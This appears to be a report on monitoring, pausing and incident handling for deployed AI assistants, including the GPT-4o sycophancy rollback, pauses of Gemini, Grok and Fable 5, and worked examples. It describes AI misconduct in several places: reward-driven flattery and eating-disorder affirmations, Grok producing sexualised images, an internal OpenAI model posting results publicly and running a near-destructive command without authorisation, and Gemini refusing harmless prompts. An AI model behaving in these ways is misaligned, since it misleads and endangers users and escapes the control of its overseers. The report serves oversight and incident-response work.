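Harbour Line has 1,000 conversations a day. At the same rates, it would get about one flag a day, which a clerk could easily review, and one harmful conversation every ten days. Its totals are too small to show a trend, and a clerk who read 50 random conversations a day would find a harmful one about once every 200 days. For a company of this size, repeated test questions and well-sorted complaints are a better use of resources than a sophisticated classifier.

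### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind of monitoring involved sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with whatever they say. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's short first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

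OpenAI had updated the personality of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, several times since its launch. In the last stage of training, the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update changed how OpenAI used feedback, memory and recent data, including by adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes give agreeable answers a thumbs-up, so the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

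The update then passed most of its tests. It scored well on fixed test sets, and people seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares them with everyone else. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that people who got this version were more likely to come back every day. Some experts who tried it by hand felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy.

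The two accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. OpenAI maintains that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI later conceded that it made "the wrong call" when it chose the good numbers over the testers' doubts.

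| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Rollout complete |
| Saturday and Sunday | Staff monitor early use and feedback, and conclude by Sunday that the model is behaving badly |
| Late Sunday night | Staff edit the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full return to an earlier version |
| About Tuesday 29 April | Rollback complete after roughly 24 hours |

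The prompt edit was quick but had a limited effect. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later explained that changing a system prompt affects a model's replies less than changing its training does. The rollback took a day because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

Meanwhile, users were posting screenshots of ChatGPT's responses. The news article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* collects several. In one, ChatGPT praises a user who claimed to have saved a toaster from a runaway trolley by sacrificing three cows and two cats. When another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT supplied them.

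### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

| Promise of May 2025 | Evidence since then |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before a release | Kept for GPT-5, in August 2025 |
| Let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a release | Unclear. OpenAI measures more of them, but its published sycophancy results for GPT-5 give no score that would have stopped the launch |
| Give hands-on testing more weight | Some. When staff testing GPT-5.5 noticed an odd verbal habit, OpenAI added an instruction against it |
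| Let volunteers try some updates early | Unclear, and OpenAI promised this only for "some cases" |
| Improve fixed tests and A/B tests | Largely kept for fixed tests |
| Test more thoroughly against its own rules for model behaviour | Some. Sheahan's method looks for broken rules, but only after release |
| Announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations | Unclear for small updates |

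The strongest evidence concerns sycophancy. On a fixed set of messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and its successor in GPT-5 scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. But OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and training a model on a score may improve the score more than it reduces the underlying fault. The commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive* accepts that making blatant flattery subtler is a large improvement in the short term, but warns that targeting one kind of misbehaviour won't work in the long run.

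OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes new sets of test cases for an October 2025 update, including one on emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a more ambitious method. The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply, and has the new model write another. Researchers or programs then look for bad behaviour and estimate how common it will be. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations this way. Its predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour were typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, although the worst were off by a factor of about ten.

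This approach would have suited the April case well, because it tests a model on ordinary conversations instead of questions written to provoke a particular fault. It can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, so an operator with a million conversations a day could still have five or more bad replies daily. OpenAI also tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, to see whether outside auditors could use it. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates are still useful to someone with no access to private data.

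None of this proves that OpenAI would act on a future warning from testers if usage figures were good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and the accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Daily return visits were one of the measures that had favoured the April update.

### A fast catch, or a warning ignored?

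The system arguably worked, since OpenAI recognised the fault three days after the rollout began, softened it the same night, and had replaced the model within about five days. It could do so because it had kept an earlier version ready. Changes of tone are hard to test for, and OpenAI argues that real-world use helps it spot the subtle ones. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good postmortem of a service outage.

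But Willison also thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting test scores over its testers, and this is hard to excuse. Its own staff had already noticed the problem, so the company didn't need hundreds of millions of users to discover it. OpenAI could also have tested for it, since Anthropic had developed a suitable test in 2022. A slower rollout wouldn't have helped much if OpenAI had judged it by the same ratings, because more weeks of thumbs-up from flattered users would only have made the company more confident.

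The rollback further weakens the case that OpenAI caught the problem quickly. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company returned to a version from late March that was itself sycophantic, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* gives a version from November 2024. OpenAI's own account doesn't identify the version, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. In March, Altman and other executives had already received a wave of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Yet the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

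Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't establish how many of the crises the chatbot caused, or which version was responsible. But they suggest that users caught the absurd flattery of late April because it was funny and easy to screenshot. People who believed milder flattery were much less likely to complain about it, so someone else had to look for it.

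### How long do faults last?

Operators don't appear to publish regular figures on how long behavioural faults go unnoticed. A few postmortems give dates that show how much time passed between the start of a fault and the first repair.

| Fault | Start | First repair | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | Prompt edit, 27 April | 3 days |
| Stray foreign characters in Claude's replies | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days |
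| Faulty choice of words in Claude Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9 or 10 days |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 days |
| Goblins in ChatGPT | November 2025 or earlier | March 2026 | About 4 months |

The last fault is harmless, but it shows how a slow change can escape attention. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that its models had begun to use goblins and similar creatures in their metaphors. In November, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for a check. Use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, but the total didn't look alarming, so OpenAI didn't investigate further.

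After another increase with GPT-5.4, engineers found that the optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded metaphors with creatures when training that personality, and the habit had spread to replies that didn't use the personality. The company withdrew it in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and had the same habit.

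A team that compares each version only with the previous one may accept every small step of a gradual drift. If it also compared new versions with a fixed one from a year ago, it would see the total change.

The five cases are a poor basis for an average. Companies publish postmortems mostly about faults that attracted attention, and an unnoticed fault has no end date. Harbour Line can still measure its own delay. Every few weeks, the manager could add an invented bad conversation to the records that staff review and time how long it takes someone to report it.

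## What should trigger a pause, and what can be paused?

Suppose a passenger sends Harbour Line a screenshot in which the assistant promises her a full refund on a non-refundable ticket. The manager doesn't yet know whether the screenshot is genuine or, if it is, whether the fault affects one reply or hundreds. She has to decide whether to keep the assistant running while somebody finds out.

### From a prompt edit to a shutdown

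She can choose from at least six responses, listed here roughly from the mildest to the strongest.

| Response | Example at Harbour Line | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the prompt | Add a line against promising refunds | The line may not work, or may cause a new fault |
| Disable a tool or topic | Answer every refund question with a link to the claim form | The fault may not stay within that topic |
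| Limit the users | Keep the assistant for staff only | Those who keep access still get the bad replies |
| Roll back | Return to last week's prompt or model | The old version may have the same fault |
| Hand over to people | Send conversations to clerks | There are too few clerks |
| Shut down | Remove the chat window | Everyone loses the service |

The order is only approximate. Passengers might never notice a rollback, but they would notice if the assistant stopped looking up bookings. The manager can also combine responses, for example by sending refund questions to clerks while the assistant keeps answering timetable questions.

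A company can rarely hand all of its assistant's conversations over to people at short notice. If each of the assistant's 1,000 daily conversations took a clerk six minutes, the company would need 100 hours of work a day, or about 17 extra clerks at six hours each. The 30 daily questions about refund deadlines would take only three hours. A company that can switch off one topic can therefore justify acting much sooner than one that can only switch off the whole assistant, but somebody has to build that switch before the incident.

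*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out an early version of this range for companies that develop the most capable models. It sorts the options into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use a model, restrictions on its features, restrictions on what people may use it for, and shutdown. Shutdown ranges from taking a model off the market to destroying its files. The proposal was meant for catastrophes, such as a model that helps somebody design a pathogen, but most of the tools suit smaller problems too. One useful tool is an allowlist of approved users, such as emergency services, who keep their access when everyone else loses it. None of these tools work on a model that people have downloaded, because the developer no longer controls access to it.

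A few weeks later, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) examined the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made that July. The gaps it found included monitoring and incident response after release.

Companies have since started using several of the tools. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a filter that blocks risky requests to one of its models and passes them to an older model, so the user still gets an answer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause a single session and ask the user to check it. There is much less public evidence that companies have written down their thresholds for acting and named the people with authority to act, as O'Brien and colleagues also wanted.

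### Five kinds of trigger

A trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, that obliges someone to act. Harbour Line could use five kinds.

| Kind of trigger | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|
| One severe event | The assistant shows a passenger somebody else's booking | Disable the booking lookup |
| A rate over a threshold | Clerks find that more than 3% of the replies they grade are wrong | Disable the topic with the most errors |
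| Loss of monitoring | The software stops recording conversations | Allow timetable questions only, and shut down if the log is still off after an hour |
| An unexplained change | The live prompt differs from the approved one | Roll back |
| An outside order | The provider withdraws the model | Switch to a spare model or to clerks |

A severe event should trigger a pause the first time it happens, because waiting for a second means letting someone else get hurt. For lesser faults, an error rate is a more sensible trigger, but it needs a minimum sample. Suppose the assistant normally gets 1% of its replies wrong and clerks grade ten replies every hour. A single error puts that hour's rate at 10%, and chance alone will produce at least one error in about one hour out of ten, so a 3% trigger would go off more than twice a day. If the clerks instead grade 100 replies together once a day, it takes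 four errors to exceed 3%, which happens by chance about once in 54 days.

O'Brien and colleagues describe an invented scenario in which software automatically cuts off all but a few approved users when customers mark more than 3% of a model's replies as unsatisfactory. They recommend low thresholds for mild responses and high ones for shutdown. Automatic triggers suit faults that spread faster than a person can react, but people also need the power to stop an assistant when no threshold has been reached, because nobody can foresee every fault.

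A loss of monitoring is easy to overlook because when the log stops, the alarms that depend on it stop too, and staff may take the lack of alarms as a good sign. An unexplained change also calls for action, even before anyone has found harm. Tessa, for example, was supposed to use only prepared replies. If it had composed a single answer of its own, even a sensible one, that would have been reason enough to switch off the feature.

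A deployer that receives an outside order to stop has to stop, so planning can only improve what happens next. Before it needs to switch models, Harbour Line should know which other model its prompt works on and should have run its evaluation suite on that model.

### When does a pause pay?

The manager with the screenshot has no certainty, only a suspicion. A simple calculation can show how strong the suspicion has to be. Suppose a pause costs 10 units in lost service, whether or not the fault is real, and a real fault that nobody stops costs 200. If *p* is the chance that the fault is real, carrying on costs 200*p* on average. Pausing is cheaper when

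200*p* > 10, or *p* > 10/200 = 5%

(If the company counts the 10 units only when the pause proves needless, the threshold is 10/210, or 4.8%.)

Most people would probably want more than a 5% chance of harm before shutting down a service. Of the pauses made right at this threshold, 19 out of 20 will turn out to be needless. If a company criticises employees for each needless pause, soon nobody will pause until the damage is obvious.

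A partial pause changes the answer. Suppose switching off refund answers costs only 3 units and prevents 90% of the harm.

| Response | Average cost | If *p* is 1% | If *p* is 10% | If *p* is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 200*p* | 2 | 20 | 100 |
| Switch off refund answers | 3 + 20*p* | 3.2 | 5 | 13 |
| Shut down | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Carrying on is cheapest below about 1.7%, switching off refund answers is cheapest from there to 35%, and shutting down is cheapest above that. The manager with her screenshot would do well to switch off refund answers immediately and leave the timetable unchanged.

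The calculation changes if withdrawing the assistant harms people who rely on it. A ferry passenger can phone the office, but someone using a support chatbot at three in the morning may have nobody else to ask. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown could cause deaths in some industries. The figures below are invented, and the cost of a missed fault stays at 200.

| Situation | Cost of a full pause | Pause if the chance exceeds |
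|---|---|---|
| Ferry assistant, with the phone line open | 10 | 5% |
| Support chatbot, with no alternative | 10 + 60 = 70 | 35% |
| Support chatbot, with a staffed phone line that meets most of the need | 10 + 15 = 25 | 12.5% |

Without an alternative, the operator should keep the chatbot running even if there is a one-in-three chance that it is faulty. With the phone line available, the operator can pause the chatbot on a much weaker suspicion, so it is best to arrange the alternative before an incident. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers agree on substitutes with their customers in advance, and that contracts require them. A substitute might be an older model, ordinary software or a person.

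Users who rely on an assistant may also suffer more from its mistakes. If the harm from a missed fault is 2,000 instead of 200, the threshold for pausing the chatbot with no alternative falls from 35% to 3.5%. A health charity can't argue that its users are too vulnerable to lose the service without also considering how much a bad answer could hurt them.

The harm counted for a missed fault should include only what a pause would prevent. If people could easily get the same dangerous answer elsewhere, and a pause would therefore prevent only a tenth of the 200 units of harm, the threshold rises to 50%. This is a legitimate argument against pausing, but if every company used it, none would ever pause.

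### Who may stop the assistant?

One person should be able to stop the assistant without anyone else's agreement. O'Brien and colleagues point to the Andon cord, which lets any worker on a Toyota production line trigger a pause. Amazon has adopted the idea in customer service, where staff can flag a product or withdraw it from sale after reports of defects.

This rule is better when a missed fault does much more harm than a needless pause. Suppose three managers judge independently, and each recognises a real fault 80% of the time and wrongly believes there is a fault 5% of the time.

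| Rule | Real faults that lead to a pause | False alarms that lead to a pause | Average cost per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 51% | about 0.01% | 10.3 |
| Any one may stop it | 99% | 14% | 2.4 |

The last column uses the earlier costs of 10 and 200 and assumes that one alarm in ten is real. Managers who talk to one another don't judge independently, so the real difference would be smaller. Requiring agreement also takes time. In O'Brien and colleagues' scenario with the automatic 3% limit, the fault appears at night, while the chief executive is asleep. The head of the security team consults a written plan and shuts the model down completely without further authorisation. By contrast, xAI took at least three hours to switch off Grok's antisemitic replies in July 2025.

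At Harbour Line, the clerk on duty could be allowed to switch off a topic, and the person on call to shut down the whole assistant. To use this authority, both would need a working switch and a supplier who answers the phone. Whoever used it would tell the prompt's owner immediately afterwards. Somebody might stop the assistant out of spite or panic, but a log would show who did it, and a mistaken stop is usually easy to reverse.

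Restarting should require more people than pausing. The owner and one person who didn't build the faulty part could decide together after looking at the test results. The company loses little if they take another hour.

### Four pauses

Real pauses are seldom this orderly. Four of the best-known ones differ in almost every respect.

| Pause | Trigger | Scope | Length | Condition for restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
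| Google's Gemini, February 2024 | Inaccurate and offensive images | Images of people | About six months | A better version and "extensive testing" |
| xAI's Grok, January 2026 | Sexualised edits of real people, and pressure from governments | Some images of people in revealing clothing | No end date | None announced |
| Anthropic's Fable 5, June 2026 | Order from the US government | The whole model, for every customer | 19 days | The government lifts the order |
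| OpenAI's long-horizon model, disclosed July 2026 | Unwanted actions during internal use | All internal use | Not stated | New tests and safeguards |

Google quickly switched off images of people in the app for Gemini, its assistant, and left the rest running. The feature had been available for about three weeks when users began posting historical pictures that got people's ethnicity wrong. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) gave two causes: Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where that made no sense, and the model had become so cautious that it refused harmless prompts.

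Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, hoped to restore the feature within a few weeks, according to Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024). Google's *New in Gemini* didn't announce a gradual return until August, starting with paying subscribers who wrote in English. The company listed improved test sets, simulated attacks and clear product principles, and continued to exclude realistic images of identifiable people and any images of minors. It gave no test scores, so outsiders couldn't judge how much the feature had improved. Still, missing the forecast was better than restoring the feature before it was fixed.

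xAI acted much more slowly, although the harm was far worse. Around the start of 2026, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. According to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026), industry watchdogs counted thousands of such requests an hour at the peak. Any sensible rate trigger would have gone off long before that, and for sexualised images of children a single confirmed case should have been enough.

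*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that by 3 January Grok's account had posted, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". A chatbot's post is weak evidence of what its maker knew. The notices that Malaysia's regulator sent to X on 3 January and to xAI on 8 January are better evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that the regulator found the replies insufficient and restricted access to Grok on 11 January, a day after Indonesia did.

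xAI's first limits came in the week before its main announcement of 14 January, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The company restricted image creation and editing to paying subscribers, with the aim of stopping anonymous abuse. That left the feature in the hands of anyone willing to pay. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, quotes the limits of 14 January. Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing for any user, and xAI would block the generation of such images in places where they are illegal.

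These limits covered too little. Nine Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and asked for sexualised versions. According to Reuters' count for 14 to 16 January, relayed by the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, Grok fulfilled 45 of 55 requests, including 17 after the reporter had said the image would be used to humiliate the person. X had announced restrictions on public output, but the reporters used private conversations. In February, Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reported that Grok was still producing such images. The count shows that a partial pause needs a test of every route to the faulty feature. It doesn't show how much the limits reduced the total, because there is no matching test from before they began.

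### An outside order and an internal pause

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for approved cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to keep both from all foreign nationals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites an American official who confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models but kept its other models available. The episode shows why an operator should know in advance which users it can separate from the rest.

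A report by Amazon researchers triggered the US government's directive to suspend access to Fable 5. The researchers had found a way around some of the model's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic called this a poor reason for a recall, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the same standard, applied to every company, would essentially halt the release of new models. After further tests, the company also reported that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, so the Amazon report had revealed no unique danger.

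If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the suspension prevented very little harm and cut off a product that, by the company's account, served hundreds of millions of people. Under the decision rule, the threshold for a pause should then be high. But Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion and ran the tests itself. The government gave no specific details of its concern in its letter, so outsiders cannot assess its case.

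The restart involved both a technical fix and negotiation with the government. Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. It promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and faster warnings about weaknesses. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome "a fragile truce". McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, warned business customers not to expect a simple return to normal because access and safeguards had changed.

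Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale to avoid such disputes. A technique's score for defeating safeguards is based on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. If governments and companies agreed on the scores, they could argue about evidence rather than about whether a threshold exists. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the scale, so companies that sell AI models would largely be writing the test for withdrawing them. An outside body should at least check the scores.

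OpenAI voluntarily paused internal use of a model that the public couldn't use. The company had built the model to work alone for very long periods and let a limited number of staff try it under supervision. The model took actions that nobody had authorised, including posting results on a public website when its instructions limited it to an internal channel. OpenAI's earlier tests had not revealed this behaviour. In response, the company turned the observed failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added monitoring of whole sessions instead of single actions.

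Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations that had gone wrong. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, but gives no number, and says that all the misses were of low severity. One missed command would have ended every program the model had permission to stop on its machine, and it did nothing only because it timed out. Under the definitions used for deployed assistants, that is a near miss, and rating it by its harmless outcome seems too lenient. By 20 July 2026, several weeks after the restart, OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

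Later pauses at OpenAI affected the training and testing of unreleased models, so no customer lost a service. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, cites an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach a critical level of skill in cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI restored a more limited way for models to run code and assessed each workload before letting it resume. Many stayed paused until staff moved them to safer systems. OpenAI says it restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. In September it announced another pause in training and tool use for its most capable models, to last until it was confident in additional safeguards.

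### When is it safe to restart?

"Until we are confident" is a weak condition because outsiders can't tell when it has been met, and insiders may feel confident sooner when the pause is expensive. A promise is an even weaker condition. Southeast Asian governments that blocked Grok said they would restore access only after xAI and X had demonstrated compliance with local law and introduced stronger safeguards, according to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies. Indonesia restored access after X gave "a written commitment containing concrete steps", and Malaysia did so after similar promises, according to RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026). Indonesia reserved the right to suspend Grok again. Two days after RTHK's report, Reuters published its finding that Grok was still making the images. Requiring Grok to pass a short test like the one the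 reporters ran would have been a better condition than a written commitment.

Harbour Line can use its 5% threshold in reverse and restart when the chance of a remaining fault falls below it. Let *p* be the chance before testing and *q* the share of replies that a real fault would spoil. After *n* clean replies to the same question, the chance is

*p*(1 − *q*)ⁿ / [*p*(1 − *q*)ⁿ + 1 − *p*]

If the manager thinks, after seeing the screenshot, that a fault is as likely as not, and a real fault would spoil 2% of replies, engineers need 146 clean replies to bring the chance of a fault below 5%. But if the fault would spoil only one reply in 500, the same 146 replies lower the chance only from 50% to 43%. The test also has to recreate the passenger's conditions as closely as possible. After a repair, the team can use the same calculation for the chance that the repair has failed, which it should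 not assume is small.

O'Brien and colleagues want a set process for authorising a restart, with extensive tests and preferably outside examiners. They also want a plan, such as permanently withdrawing the model, for faults that nobody can repair. A gradual return limits the damage if the tests were wrong. Google began its return with one group of subscribers, and OpenAI began with limited internal access. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on its own services in one day.

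The manager should avoid announcing a date for the restart. Once customers have planned around a date, missing it makes the pause more disruptive, so everyone has a reason to judge the test results good enough.

### Commercial pressure and written triggers

A pause mostly harms the company, while users bear most of the harm from a missed fault. Suppose Harbour Line counts only 50 of the 200 units of harm from a missed fault because the rest falls on passengers. Its threshold for pausing then rises from 5% to 20% without anyone lying about the evidence.

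O'Brien and colleagues expected this pressure to grow. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because it made things up. Few customers could have come to depend on either so quickly. Once other businesses have built products on a model, withdrawing it breaks those products, and customers may move to a less cautious competitor. Contracts that guarantee a minimum uptime can add to the pressure to restart.

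The four later pauses fit this expectation only partly. xAI at first kept its image tool available to paying customers, but Google kept a popular feature switched off for half a year during fierce competition. The Fable 5 pause isn't evidence either way, because Anthropic had no choice.

Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, criticised a company text on safety for favouring the release of models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of an immediate threat. His criticism concerns release, but a similar standard for pausing would put the threshold close to 100%. That makes sense only if a pause does nearly as much harm as the disaster it might prevent. OpenAI's counterargument is that deployment exposes faults that tests miss, and the long-horizon model supports this. But that deployment was small, internal and closely watched, so it supports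 limited trials much more strongly than it supports keeping a public assistant running after a warning.

Contracts can reduce some of the pressure. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers reserve the right to restrict a model, exempt safety pauses from uptime guarantees, and work out refunds before release so that the cost isn't a surprise. They also mention a mutual fund, like those shipowners have, that would cover part of a company's losses when it has to withdraw a model. A simpler measure for Harbour Line is to avoid tying the manager's bonus to the number of conversations the assistant handles.

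Written triggers should help as well, because people agree on them before they know which product they will have to stop. There is very little evidence on whether companies follow them. Google and OpenAI explained their pauses in public, but neither cited a threshold it had written down beforehand, and the reports about xAI don't mention one either. Anthropic acted on an order that it thought its own standards didn't justify. These companies may have internal triggers that they don't publish.

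The closest public example is OpenAI's work on Astra in August 2026. The company had a written threshold for critical cyber capability, and it strengthened its controls when early signs suggested the model might reach that threshold, without waiting for confirmation. But the Hugging Face incident happened at about the same time, so outsiders can't tell whether the threshold would have been enough by itself. The model also wasn't earning money yet.

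Anthropic has now publicly committed to one trigger. When it confirms a technique of the most severe class, such as one attackers are using to cripple a power grid, it will immediately begin deploying preliminary countermeasures. These need not include a pause, and the commitment applies only after Anthropic has confirmed the severity. Harbour Line could do better with little effort by recording every time a trigger goes off, who responded, how quickly, and why anyone decided to carry on.

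## How is an incident handled from first report to closure?

Marlow Pharmacy, a fictional chain of 14 shops, has an assistant that answers customers' questions about medicines. The shops sell a fictional children's fever syrup in two strengths. A four-year-old needs 10 ml of the weaker syrup or 5 ml of the stronger one. On Tuesday at 4 p.m., the company adds a line to the assistant's prompt: "Answer dose questions in one sentence." Before the change, the assistant asked which bottle the customer had. Now it sometimes recommends 10 ml without asking, which is double the correct dose if the customer has the stronger syrup.

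### The first hour

At 8.50 on Wednesday morning, a father phones one of the shops. He gave his daughter 10 ml last night because the assistant recommended it, and he has just noticed the word "strong" on the label. The pharmacist first tells him what to do for the child. She then asks for a screenshot and fills in an incident form with the question, the reply, the time, whether anyone acted on it, and a callback number. She doesn't test the assistant before reporting it, because a correct answer on the second try would prove little.

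The form reaches the operations manager at 9.00. Only one person has complained, but she gives the incident the highest severity rating because somebody acted on the answer and a child could be hurt. She leaves a broken opening-hours page, reported half an hour earlier, until later. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by the standards agency NIST as SP 800-61 Revision 3, recommends this kind of ranking and advises against handling incidents in order of arrival.

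The manager then puts herself in charge. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, calls this person the incident commander. It makes the commander accountable for declaring the incident, taking the model offline and producing the postmortem, while engineers do the technical work. Nelson and colleagues only suggest that organisations consider naming a lead. Virginia ODGA's template for state agencies makes the system's owner accountable for leading the investigation. That would be awkward at Marlow, where the prompt's owner would be investigating his own decision to approve the faulty line. The manager also stays out of the diagnosis, because someone busy reading logs can easily forget that nobody has phoned the customers.

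At 9.12 she switches off all dose answers, which Marlow's written triggers allow her to do alone, and the assistant gives out the pharmacists' phone number instead. The engineer then copies the conversation logs, both versions of the prompt and the leaflets the assistant searches. He also suspends the automatic deletion of old logs and starts a record of every step the team takes.

The guides differ on whether to contain the problem or preserve the evidence first. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containment, but Virginia's template has the owner stop a harmful system first, if possible, and then preserve the evidence immediately. Virginia's order is better for dose advice, because another parent could read a wrong answer while the engineer copies files, and switching off a topic doesn't have to erase any evidence. Copying first makes more sense after a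 break-in, when shutting down a computer can destroy traces in its memory. Nelson and colleagues describe a trade-off between recovering quickly and watching an attacker to learn more. Marlow has no attacker to watch, so it gains nothing by leaving the fault running.

### Reaching the customers

A second pharmacist starts reading saved conversations at 9.30. Since Tuesday afternoon, 28 customers have asked about the syrup, and five received the wrong dose. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can make an incident look smaller than it is and let it continue elsewhere. So she also checks the 11 other medicines that Marlow sells in more than one strength, and finds a sixth wrong answer, about an allergy syrup.

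Four of the six customers, including the father, had logged in, so Marlow has their phone numbers. The pharmacist calls the other three by 10.15, long before anyone knows the cause. For the two anonymous customers, the company puts a warning on its website, in its shops and at the top of the chat window:

> Did our assistant give you a dose for a child's medicine since 4 p.m. on Tuesday? Do not give another dose until you have checked the bottle with a pharmacist. If your child has already had a dose, call us now. The assistant may have given the wrong amount for the stronger syrup.

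Virginia ODGA's checklist for such notices starts with what happened and ends with the steps people can take to protect themselves. That order suits a leak of personal data, but a parent holding a bottle needs the instruction first. The template also has a gap here. It requires a notice when inaccurate AI-generated personal information has affected a decision, but its list of required notices doesn't cover general advice that turns out to be wrong. (Whether Marlow must also inform a regulator depends on the law where it operates.)

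### What the logs must contain

The engineer can find the cause only if the software saved enough about each reply.

| What to save | Question it answers at Marlow |
|---|---|
| Time and conversation number | Did the bad reply come before or after the edit? |
| Prompt version, and the full text sent to the model | Was the new line in use? |
| Model version and settings | Did the provider change the model in the same week? |
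| Retrieved documents and their versions | Which leaflet did the model receive? |
| Tool calls and their results | Did a stock lookup return the wrong bottle? |
| Filter decisions, including any text removed | Did a filter cut a question about the strength? |
| The raw reply and the reply on the screen | What did the model generate, and what did the father read? |

Most of these items also appear in the Coalition for Secure AI's guide, including the raw output, which nobody can reliably recreate by repeating the prompt. The guide mentions filter events mainly as signs of a possible incident, but Marlow should log every filter decision, including those that seemed harmless at the time. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that evidence can disappear if an organisation doesn't plan to record prompts, tool calls, retrieved sources and plugin changes.

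Storage is cheap: if each of 600 daily conversations takes 50 kilobytes, a year of logs comes to about 11 gigabytes. Privacy is a much bigger problem, because the logs contain many details about people's illnesses. The Coalition for Secure AI advises organisations to decide at the design stage how long to keep data. Marlow might keep full conversations for 90 days, let only a few named people open them, and suspend deletion when an incident begins.

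### Testing rival causes with replays

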